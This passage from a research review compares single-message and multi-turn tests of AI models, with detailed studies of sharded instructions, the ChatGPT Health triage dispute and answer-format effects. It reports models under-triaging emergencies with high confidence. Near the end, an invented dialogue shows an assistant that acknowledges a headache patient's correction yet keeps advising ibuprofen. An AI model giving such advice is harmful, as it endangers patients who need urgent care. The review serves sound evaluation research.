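The first shard always states the goal. The others must together contain the rest of the instruction and make sense in any order. A language model plays the user. It has access to all the shards, and on each turn it picks the one that best fits the conversation, rephrases it and sends it. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the shards run out. The assistant can therefore make several attempts in conversation, but only one when it gets the full problem at once.

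Laban and Hayashi compared five ways of delivering the same information to two OpenAI models. The scores below are averages over four tasks: writing Python code, writing database queries, issuing commands to other programs, and school maths.

| Condition | What the assistant receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Concat | All the shards as a list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
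| Sharded | One shard per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a last message repeating every shard | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, with all earlier shards repeated | 65.3% | 61.8% |

Rewording, measured by the difference between full and concat, lowered GPT-4o's score by only 2 points. Sending the same shards one at a time lowered it by another 32.

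The main experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and more than 200,000 conversations, and added two tasks, writing captions for tables and summarising documents. Scores on the concat version averaged 95.1% of those on the full version, partly because Laban and Hayashi discarded any instruction whose concat version scored less than 80% of the full version's score in trial runs. They describe the typical fall as 25 points, from 90% with the full instruction to 65% in conversation. They also report an average loss of 39%, the mean of the proportional losses on all six tasks. This mean gives captions and summaries the same weight as the other tasks, although no model scored above 57% on either.

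Splitting an instruction into just two parts lowered scores. Splitting up a translation task did not, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did at least as well when each message added two more sentences of a German document as when they received it all at once. The loss seems to come from having to revise earlier answers. A new sentence to translate leaves the earlier translations as they were, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer to Jay's problem.

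### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that an assistant can no longer do some tasks in conversation, or that it does them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. If S is the set of scores, from 0 to 100, that an assistant gets on one instruction, then

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

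Both are then averages over all the instructions. Suppose an assistant tries five problems ten times each. With full instructions, it always solves four and never solves the fifth, so its average is 80%. In conversation, that average could fall to 60% in very different ways.

| Version | Successes in ten runs, by problem | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
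| Conversation, consistent assistant | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation, erratic assistant | 8, 8, 7, 7, 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

On a problem the erratic assistant solves eight times in ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Both are also 100 on the other three problems it sometimes solves. It never solves the fifth, which counts as 0 in each average.

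The models in the experiment behaved more like the erratic assistant. Their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction, rose by 112% to about 50 points. The gap was still about 30 points with the deliberate randomness turned off in both the assistant and the simulated user. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

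The name "aptitude" makes this measure sound stricter than it is. On a task marked right or wrong, an assistant that succeeds in only two of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore shows that most tasks remained possible in conversation, but not that a user who asks once is likely to succeed.

### Early answers that persist

An assistant that hears Jay's first four facts and replies "three hours" has to throw that answer away when it learns about the melting. In the code and maths conversations, assistants averaged 30.9% when they made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth.

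That comparison may exaggerate the harm. A conversation ends at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt always falls in the final turn. Some answers may therefore have counted as late only because they were correct and ended the conversation.

The recap condition gives better evidence. Its last message contains every shard, as in the concat condition, but GPT-4o scored 76.6% with recap and 90.9% with concat. The 14-point difference has to come from the conversation before the recap. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from full instructions. This suggests that the models were patching old answers when they should have started again.

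Recap recovered about half of the loss for both models. Snowball recovered 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Recap is less practical because nobody knows in advance which message will be last, but a user who isn't making progress can do something similar. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the assistant to collect everything the user has told it, then pasting that into a new conversation.

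A long conversation lowers scores much less when the last message contains the whole request. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took requests that made sense on their own and put up to seven related questions before them, with answers already written by a strong model. They had GPT-4.1 compare each model's final answer with the same model's answer to the request alone. If a model did equally well both ways, its answer in the conversation would win 50% of the time. That answer won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

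Some of that shortfall may be a matter of taste, because an answer that avoids repeating what came earlier can look thin beside one written from scratch, and this comparison didn't correct for length. When Graf and colleagues compared both kinds of answer with a fixed set of another model's answers and corrected for length, GPT-5 Chat's win rate fell from 88.5% to 83.5% and GPT-5.2's only from 83.5% to 82.1%. These losses are small compared with those in the sharded test, where the history contained the model's own premature answers and the last message was only a fragment.

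### Is the simulated user too passive?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is passive. It never corrects a wrong assumption, and the assistant may take its silence for agreement. When the assistant says "three hours", the simulated user replies only that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, while a real person might add "so that can't be right". Liu, Zhu and colleagues also defend the assistant's early guess, because developers train assistants to be helpful and users tend to prefer a provisional answer to another question. If they are right, scores fall partly because of how researchers built the simulated user.

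Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request. The assistant receives only that request. The mediator follows guidelines that another model wrote after comparing a few failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. One guideline is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. In Jay's case, the mediator would drop the "three hours" and pass on the rate, the target and the melting.

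| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7% as GPT-5.2's full score, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

These results are good evidence for the mediator but weak evidence for the objection. Liu and colleagues didn't change the simulated user, which was equally passive with and without the mediator. The mediator had no information about the task beyond what was in the conversation. It recovered more than half of the loss from the same messages, so they must have contained information that the assistant had failed to use.

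This also weakens their theoretical argument that a bigger model can't recover information users leave out. The argument holds for the early turns, but by the end of any failed conversation in this test, the user has revealed every shard.

An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only slightly, from 53.6% to 54.7%. The mediator may have done better because it discarded the assistant's guesses, which would fit the recap result.

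A direct test of the objection would compare a simulated user who points out wrong assumptions with a passive one who gives the same facts in the same number of messages. Even an active user could correct only some mistakes. For example, someone who asks how long the snowballs will take doesn't know that the answer is five hours, but they might notice that the assistant has left out the melting.

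Laban and Hayashi think their simulated user is, if anything, too easy, because it always supplies every fact and never gives up in frustration. Both criticisms could be right, since the simulated user provides an unusual amount of information but unusually little feedback. Nobody has measured which affects scores more.

### When rewording does the damage

Rewording lowered scores only slightly in the tests above, but it can lower them a lot when an assistant has to search for documents before answering, because the user's words become the search query. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into shards and tested ten language models with seven search methods. Each question required combining facts from several documents. A shard might describe a television show as the one "created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire".

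They divided the total loss into two parts:

full − sharded = (full − concat) + (concat − sharded)

The first bracket measures the effect of rewording, and the second measures the effect of spreading the shards over several turns. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. With BM25, which matches keywords, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points. Spreading the shards over turns then raised it by 5.2, because every new message triggered a new search that could find what the previous one had missed. The net loss was 6.5 points. With HippoRAG, which first picks out the names in a query, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points, but spreading the shards over turns lowered it by another 3.4.

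A tester who compared only the full question with the conversation would see similar losses and might blame the conversation for both, which would be wrong for BM25.

On average, answers scored 11.7% lower in conversation when the system searched with all the user's messages so far. Better searching wouldn't remove the whole loss, because answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower when both the single question and the conversation had turned up every relevant passage. Handa and Azad also found the pattern of erratic performance, with unreliability up by 47% and aptitude down by only 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in the test, lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7.

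### Users who change their minds

In Jay's case, the user adds facts but never changes them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added users who revise a detail (a restaurant in New York, then one in Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (find a restaurant, then book a table). They started with existing test problems and had a language model invent earlier versions that the user abandons. The user's final request is always the original problem, so the original answer key still applies.

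On school maths, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% when the whole problem came in one message. It scored 96.0% when the user revealed two of the facts later, 97.0% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches of task. With two of each, it scored 80.5%. In that last version, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98.0% to 82.0% and Kimi K2.6 from 96.5% to 79.5%. Losses were often smaller on software repair, where GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repair, but mainly because it reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

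Tack and colleagues also tried restating the user's complete current request at every turn. On database queries with two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it scored on single messages. As with the recap, the earlier conversation lowered the score somewhat even when the assistant had a correct and complete request.

The 3-point loss from late facts is far smaller than the losses in 2025. Newer models may be one reason, but the test was also easier. The user withheld only two facts and later introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which let the assistant know that its earlier information was incomplete. The passive user gives no such signal.

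Current models still score much lower in conversation when tested with the original shards. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 of Laban and Hayashi's tasks and scored only the final answer. The average score fell from 91.7% for single messages to 55.4% in conversation. The table shows four of the newer models, with the single-message score first.

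| Model | Maths | Code | Database | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 56% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

The loss on code has nearly disappeared for three of these four models, whereas in 2025 GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on the same kind of task. On the database task, five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43% in conversation, although they range from a small open model to Claude Sonnet 5. Such different models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so something in the test may be limiting their scores. There was also no concat version, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from rewording.

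The study mainly examined what happens when a user suggests a change. In one example, a customer buying 4 bags for $300 asks about buying 2, which would cost $150. The customer then either accepts the change or drops it. In a neutral version, the customer only asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags.

| Version | Average score in conversation |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
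| Two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and accepted | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and rejected | 47.4% |

Rejected suggestions lowered scores the most, even though they should not affect the answer. When a model solved a task without the interruption but failed it after a rejection, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected detail. Putting the suggestion and its rejection into the single message also lowered scores, by 7.5 points, so part of the drop is not due to conversation. Scores fell further with repetition. After four rejected suggestions, four models scored an average of 20.8 points lower than with no interruption, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of clarification.

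The seemingly robust scores on code are also fragile. Two questions about the name of the required function lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 99% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 58%.

### Training assistants to cope

If an assistant can solve a problem from one message, it can in principle teach itself to solve it in conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models of modest size this way in *Found in Conversation*. The models first learned from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail, which made them too reluctant to answer. Each model then learned from a frozen copy of itself. The copy received all the shards in one message while the model received them in conversation, and training moved the model's choice of words in the final answer closer to the copy's. Afterwards, the models' scores on school maths in conversation were 92% to 100% of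 their original single-message scores.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, focused on the replies an assistant gives before its final answer. They call it "self-contamination" when a model's early mistakes become part of what it reads later. Their method trains the model to make each intermediate reply closer to what it would probably say if it could see the user's messages but none of its own earlier replies. Qwen2.5-7B's score in conversation rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, closing about half the gap to its score on full instructions. The method also trains the final answer on a clean statement of the whole task, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the earlier replies did on their own.

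When users changed their minds, Chen and colleagues showed the frozen copy only the current version of the task. This raised the average score of four models from 40.3% to 51.1%. After a rejected suggestion, though, this method did no better than ordinary training on example answers (38.6% against 39.1%).

Training of this kind can lower a model's scores on other tests. Graf and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 artificial conversations. Its win rate against its own single-message answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its scores on tests of instruction following and general knowledge each fell by about five points. Adding conversations at a later stage, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, brought most of the benefit with almost none of the losses.

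A further problem with the other three methods is that the researchers created the training and test conversations in the same way. A model can learn that a short opening request means more shards will follow. That habit helps in the test, but the model would ask real users needless questions when their short requests are already complete.

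## How much of the difference comes from wording and answer format?

A written case and a conversation often differ in wording and answer format as well as in how the assistant gets its facts. In CRAFT-MD, removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's score more than switching to conversation did. A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health-advice service, is useful for studying wording and answer format apart from the effects of conversation, because every test in it used a single message.

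### The ChatGPT Health study

Within days of OpenAI launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it told people how soon to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood test results. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers. The variations changed the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

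The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and, if it would normally ask clarifying questions, "still choose the best TRIAGE option using what's here".

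When D was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option 33 out of 64 times (52%), an error called under-triage. Its answers were also too urgent 65% of the time for patients who could safely have stayed at home.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

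One of the journal's reviewers had made a similar point before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels. In the published peer-review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that a letter can be matched to the correct level the same way every time, with less subjective interpretation. Standard wording also let them isolate the effects of race, gender and the other variations. They confirm that they used one template and tested no alternatives, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

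They also argue that 52% is probably a lower bound on the real error rate, because real users describe their symptoms less clearly than a tidy written case does. They may be right about missing facts, but they assume that the prompt caused none of the errors and overlook that a real user can answer questions.

The confidence score restored little of the nuance that a single-letter answer removes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for case difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a similar test with the same kind of letter answer. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

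### Four cases behind the headline

The 64 emergency answers come from only four cases, two versions each of two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

| Case | Under-triaged answers |
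|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the answers, so repeating a case 16 times added much less evidence than 16 different cases would have. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), nevertheless describes the result as under-triage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

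Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling these with the original two conditions lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The six conditions were not chosen to match the ones ChatGPT Health's users have, so neither figure measures how often it misses real emergencies.

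### One asthma case, two answer formats

In the revised version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report two studies of how the format affected these results. The first used 17 new scenarios, which language models drafted under a doctor's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% on patient-style messages with the original restrictions and 70.1% on the same messages when the models could answer freely. The answer format, the background instructions and the other restrictions changed together, so it is unclear which of them produced the gain.

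A narrower test changed only the answer format. Each model answered the same asthma case 25 times with a multiple-choice letter and 25 times in free text.

| Model | Sent to emergency care, letter | Sent to emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

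Three of the models passed or failed depending on the answer format. In a smaller test, adding only the instruction about clarifying questions made almost no difference, perhaps because no one would have answered them.

This asthma case was new, though, not one that ChatGPT Health got wrong. On the original cases, the models looked worse with free text.

### The original cases in four formats

In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models all 60 original cases, but only in the plainest of the 16 variations. A language model rewrote each case as a message from a patient, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. A doctor then checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them. The two wordings and two kinds of answer made four formats.

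| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Patient wording did not lower accuracy when the models answered with a letter, and free-text answers made little difference to overall accuracy when the original wording was kept. Accuracy was clearly lower than with the original prompt only when patient wording and free-text answers were combined.

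Overall accuracy varied by less than six points across the four formats. Ravenda and colleagues, who kept the scoring the same, found drops of 25 to 37 points from written cases to conversations, so format is unlikely to explain most of that gap. In the four-format comparison, the facts in a case also mattered more than its format. With the original prompt, the models scored 86.7% on cases with measurements and 76.9% on cases without them.

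On the emergency cases, however, the same six models under-triaged 17% of the time in one format and 50% in another, so a newspaper could have reported either number as the rate at which AI misses emergencies.

The 17% doesn't show that the original 52% was wrong, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, not ChatGPT Health. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini, a small model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their figure with ChatGPT Health's results on the same plain variation, where it under-triaged one of the four cases. But that comparison overstates ChatGPT Health's performance, because it got the symptoms-only asthma case wrong in 15 of 16 variations, and the plain one happened to be the exception.

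Instructions can affect scores more than the answer format does. When the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant's score on the patient-worded cases rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The instruction also renamed the four levels, and each model ran only once per case with it.

The order of the answer options may matter too. The letter A meant an emergency in the first study's new cases, while D meant an emergency in the second study. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on an earlier version of the patient-worded cases. Gemma 3 4B scored 55% with letters and 72% in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, its letter score rose to 70%, so the original order explains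 most of its difficulty with letters. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with letters (82%) than in free text (72%), and shuffling changed its letter score by less than three points.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. From the activity while a model was reading a case, the researchers could tell almost perfectly whether the case was an emergency, whichever answer format followed. This similarity between formats is partly guaranteed, because the models read from left to right and the instruction to answer with a letter came after the case. When the models were about to choose a letter, the emergency signal was clearly weaker in two of the three models. This suggests that the format affects the choice of answer more than the reading of the case. But directly altering the internal features linked to the format changed at most two of 60 answers, so the cause remains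 unknown.

### Turning conditional advice into one letter

Free-text answers are hard to score because many don't recommend a single level of urgency. In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a keyword count suggested that 60% of the free-text answers to patient-worded cases recommended more urgent care if something the model didn't know turned out to be true. In 37%, the model asked the patient a question. The study used two language models as judges and instructed them to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

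In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin runs short) immediately and to see someone that day. They told him to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The judges often scored this advice as C. The scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so a judge has to score "today" as one or the other.

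The two judges sometimes disagreed badly. Of the six free-text answers to the original wording of this case, one judge counted one as emergency advice and the other counted five. Across all four emergency cases in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% by the first judge's scores and 25% by the second's.

Scoring the ketoacidosis advice as C also seems too harsh. The symptoms-only case describes the same patient as the version with measurements, where his glucose and ketones are both high. The advice would therefore send him to the emergency department whether he checked them or was unable to. The risk is that he remembers only "see someone today", which no single-message test can measure.

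Fraile Navarro and colleagues go too far when they describe the advice behind the letter and free-text answers as identical. Each answer came from a separate run, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model may actually have recommended less urgent care when it wrote in prose. A better test would use answers that contain both an explanation and a letter, hide the letter, and ask judges to choose a letter from the explanation alone.

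Other researchers have scored conditional advice more generously. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an early test of ChatGPT on 45 written cases, includes a woman whose asthma has worsened for three days. ChatGPT advised emergency care if she had difficulty breathing, and otherwise an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers marked this correct because she was already short of breath. A judge who ignored the condition might have marked it wrong. When the urgency of an answer was unclear, the researchers also asked ChatGPT how quickly to seek care, and sometimes whether to go to the emergency department, which gave it more chances to produce a clear answer.

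In all four formats of the ChatGPT Health replication, the test ended after the model's first message. The results show how wording and answer format affect performance on a written case, but not how the same models would have done with a patient who replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with scripted replies, which they consider the most important experiment missing from this research.

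### Doctors also do better with a list

Answer format also affects doctors' scores. In *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*, Pham, Roy and colleagues (2009) gave 350 French rheumatologists the same written case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who was about to start a drug that can reactivate tuberculosis, and asked what they would check first. Three checks were mandatory in France: any history of tuberculosis, a chest X-ray and a tuberculin skin test.

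The researchers randomly gave each doctor one of three answer sheets. With open questions, 50% of the doctors named all three checks. With a list of 35 correct and 38 incorrect items, 84% selected all three, and with a list of only the correct items, 95% did. The mixed list still helped doctors, but it also led some to choose incorrect items. For example, 40% chose a blood sugar test, which nobody had suggested in answer to the open questions.

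Some of the gap may come from scoring. When asked about other tests, many doctors who got the open questions wrote "tuberculosis" without naming a test. They may have had the skin test in mind, but a marker can't assume so.

### Who types in the case

Symptom checkers are programs that ask about symptoms and suggest a cause or a level of urgency. Testing one with a written case adds another source of variation, because someone has to read the case and answer the program's questions on the patient's behalf. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had people without medical training enter the same 114 cases into a checker made by the company Healthily.

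When three testers could interpret the cases freely, all three got the same most likely condition in only 32% of cases. This rose to 64% when the main complaints were fixed in advance and testers had strict rules for answering every other question. Healthily released new versions of the checker between these rounds, so the rules may not account for the whole increase. Even in the strict round, the checker's accuracy was 44%, 51% and 57% with the three testers, and all three entered exactly what the case said in only 35 of the 114 cases. Healthily paid for the study, employed some of the researchers and benefits if people blame low scores on testers, but a 13-point spread from the same cases and instructions is still hard to dismiss.

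Expertise may also help. Jungmann, Klan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, had six people enter 20 textbook cases into Ada, another symptom checker. On the adult cases, Ada's first suggestion matched the textbook 79% of the time for psychotherapists, 58% for psychology students and 63% for laypeople. Each group had only two people, and one of the psychotherapists was the study's first author, so this is weak evidence. Still, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* plausibly suggests that doctors are better at working out what a written case implies and may understand the program's terms better.

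Like these testers, an AI patient turns a case file into answers to an assistant's questions. Two AI patients can give an assistant different evidence from the same file, just as two testers can. Anyone comparing assistants should therefore use the same AI patient for all of them and run each case several times.

### Keeping the format and scoring fixed

A tester can compare a written case fairly with a simulated user only if both use the same answer format and scoring. If the written case ends with four lettered options, the conversation with the simulated user should end with the same four in the same order. If the conversation ends in free-form advice, the written case should too, and the same judge should score both under the same rules.

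Those rules need to cover conditional advice. The judge could apply each condition to the facts in the case file. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the headache to call an ambulance if her neck is stiff. Her neck is stiff, so the judge should count this as emergency advice, whether the assistant gave it in response to the written case or during the conversation. The judge can separately note whether the assistant made the condition clear enough for her to act on.

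A tester who needs the assistant to pick a lettered option can let it give advice in its own words first, then ask it to pick. Scoring both the advice and the chosen option, with written case descriptions and with simulated users, would show how much of any difference between the two tests comes from the answer format.

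## Which failures does each method show, and which does it miss?

A written case is the better test of what an assistant knows and of whether one irrelevant detail changes its advice. A conversation with a simulated user can also show an assistant failing to ask an essential question, settling on an answer too soon, or sticking to a mistake after the user has corrected it. Some failures rarely appear in either test, and the simulated user causes some of the apparent failures in conversation.

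### Unasked questions and early conclusions

MedDialogRubrics gives the most direct count of missed questions, because it has an expert-approved list of must-ask questions for each case. Gong and colleagues gave four models up to 12 turns to interview an AI patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, matching about 52% of the list after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 was below 30% after four turns but kept improving. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B barely got past 30% to 35%, even with more turns.

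Gong and colleagues describe this measure in one place as coverage of the list and in another as precision, the share of an assistant's questions that match the list, so the exact share of the list that assistants missed is uncertain. The list also mixes warning signs with questions about work, sleep and the patient's worries, so an assistant that misses half of it hasn't necessarily missed anything dangerous.

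Of the 943 failed conversations that Mohamed and colleagues read, 30% lacked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with heart failure gets breathless lying down. Another 13% ended with a label that was too broad, and 9% ended without a usable diagnosis.

The number of questions is a poor measure of whether an assistant stopped too soon. On the same 60 difficult cases, HuatuoGPT averaged 5.3 turns and got 25% right, while one physician averaged 5.6 turns and got 45% right. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro asked noticeably few questions, which may have lowered its score, but some models asked several and still took a poor history.

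### One wrong answer after another

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, looked for errors that carry over from one answer to the next. They took 238 threads from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients, and sent each patient's messages, in order, to five models. Each model saw its own earlier answers in place of the doctor's. A judge model compared every answer with the doctor's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

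| Model | Score, opening question | Score, second follow-up | Same follow-up, after the doctor's earlier answers | Wrong after a wrong answer | Wrong after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 41% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 35% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 44% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 41% | 22% |

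Some threads are harder than others, which could produce the difference between the last two columns even if models never built on their mistakes. If half the threads were easy, with 5% wrong answers, half were hard, with 40%, and no error affected later answers, 36% of the answers after a wrong one would still be wrong, compared with 19% of the answers after any other.

Munnangi and Savage therefore ran a better test, in which they replaced each model's earlier answers with the doctor's. If earlier errors were the main problem, scores should have risen. Three of the five models did worse, Claude Haiku did slightly better, and the change for Gemini could be due to chance. They conclude that scores fall mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

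Some of the apparent difficulty may come from having to match the doctor's answer. The judge expected a model to include any warning the doctor had volunteered. The patients also wrote their follow-ups in reply to a doctor, so some may have made little sense after a model's different answer. Showing the model the doctor's earlier answers fixes the second problem but not the first.

### Support that gets worse with length

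The whole conversation matters more in emotional support than in diagnosis. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as therapists for 50 AI patients with anxiety, depression or both. Its five rating scales, written with clinical psychologists, run from 1 to 6 and cover matters such as clinical competence and the relationship with the patient. Average scores ranged from 2.16 for Qwen3-4B to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worst on the scale for faults typical of AI, such as wordiness and unnatural phrasing.

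Scores fell on all five scales when conversations ran to 40 messages instead of 20, and were up to 5% lower for patients with severe symptoms. One psychologist criticised an assistant for offering four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, who might be unable to choose among them. A written question about treating depression would probably not reveal this problem.

The effect of conversation length is less certain than the finding that scores are low overall. A longer conversation gives the AI patient more time to repeat itself or drift from its profile, which could lower the score even if the assistant did nothing wrong. The ratings are also fairly subjective. Rank correlations between pairs of psychologists who rated the same conversations ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, and the judge model agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

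### Corrections that change too little

An assistant can acknowledge a correction and still fail to act on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests for writing, planning and code, then had the user explain what they meant. On the coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of all tasks when the explanation came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first.

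In a small follow-up test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. None of these tasks was medical, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), also non-medical, describes a related failure in which an assistant gets a helpful reply from the user and then forgets part of the original request.

In this invented exchange with the woman with the headache, the assistant fails to ask a question it should have asked, then changes its advice too little when she corrects it. She begins, "My head really hurts and my neck is stiff. I was lifting a suitcase." The assistant replies, "That sounds like a strained neck. Try a heat pack and some ibuprofen." She corrects it, saying, "My neck was fine when I picked it up. The headache came first, all at once." The assistant says, "Thanks, that's useful to know. Rest your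 neck, carry on with the ibuprofen, and see a doctor if it hasn't settled in a few days."

The assistant thanked her for mentioning a fact that meant she should go to hospital, but it kept treating her for a strained neck. It also never asked about her medicines, which would have brought up the card about bleeding. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone who takes an anticoagulant. A judge who saw only the final advice would know it was wrong, but would not know that the assistant had two chances to get it right.

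### What written cases show better

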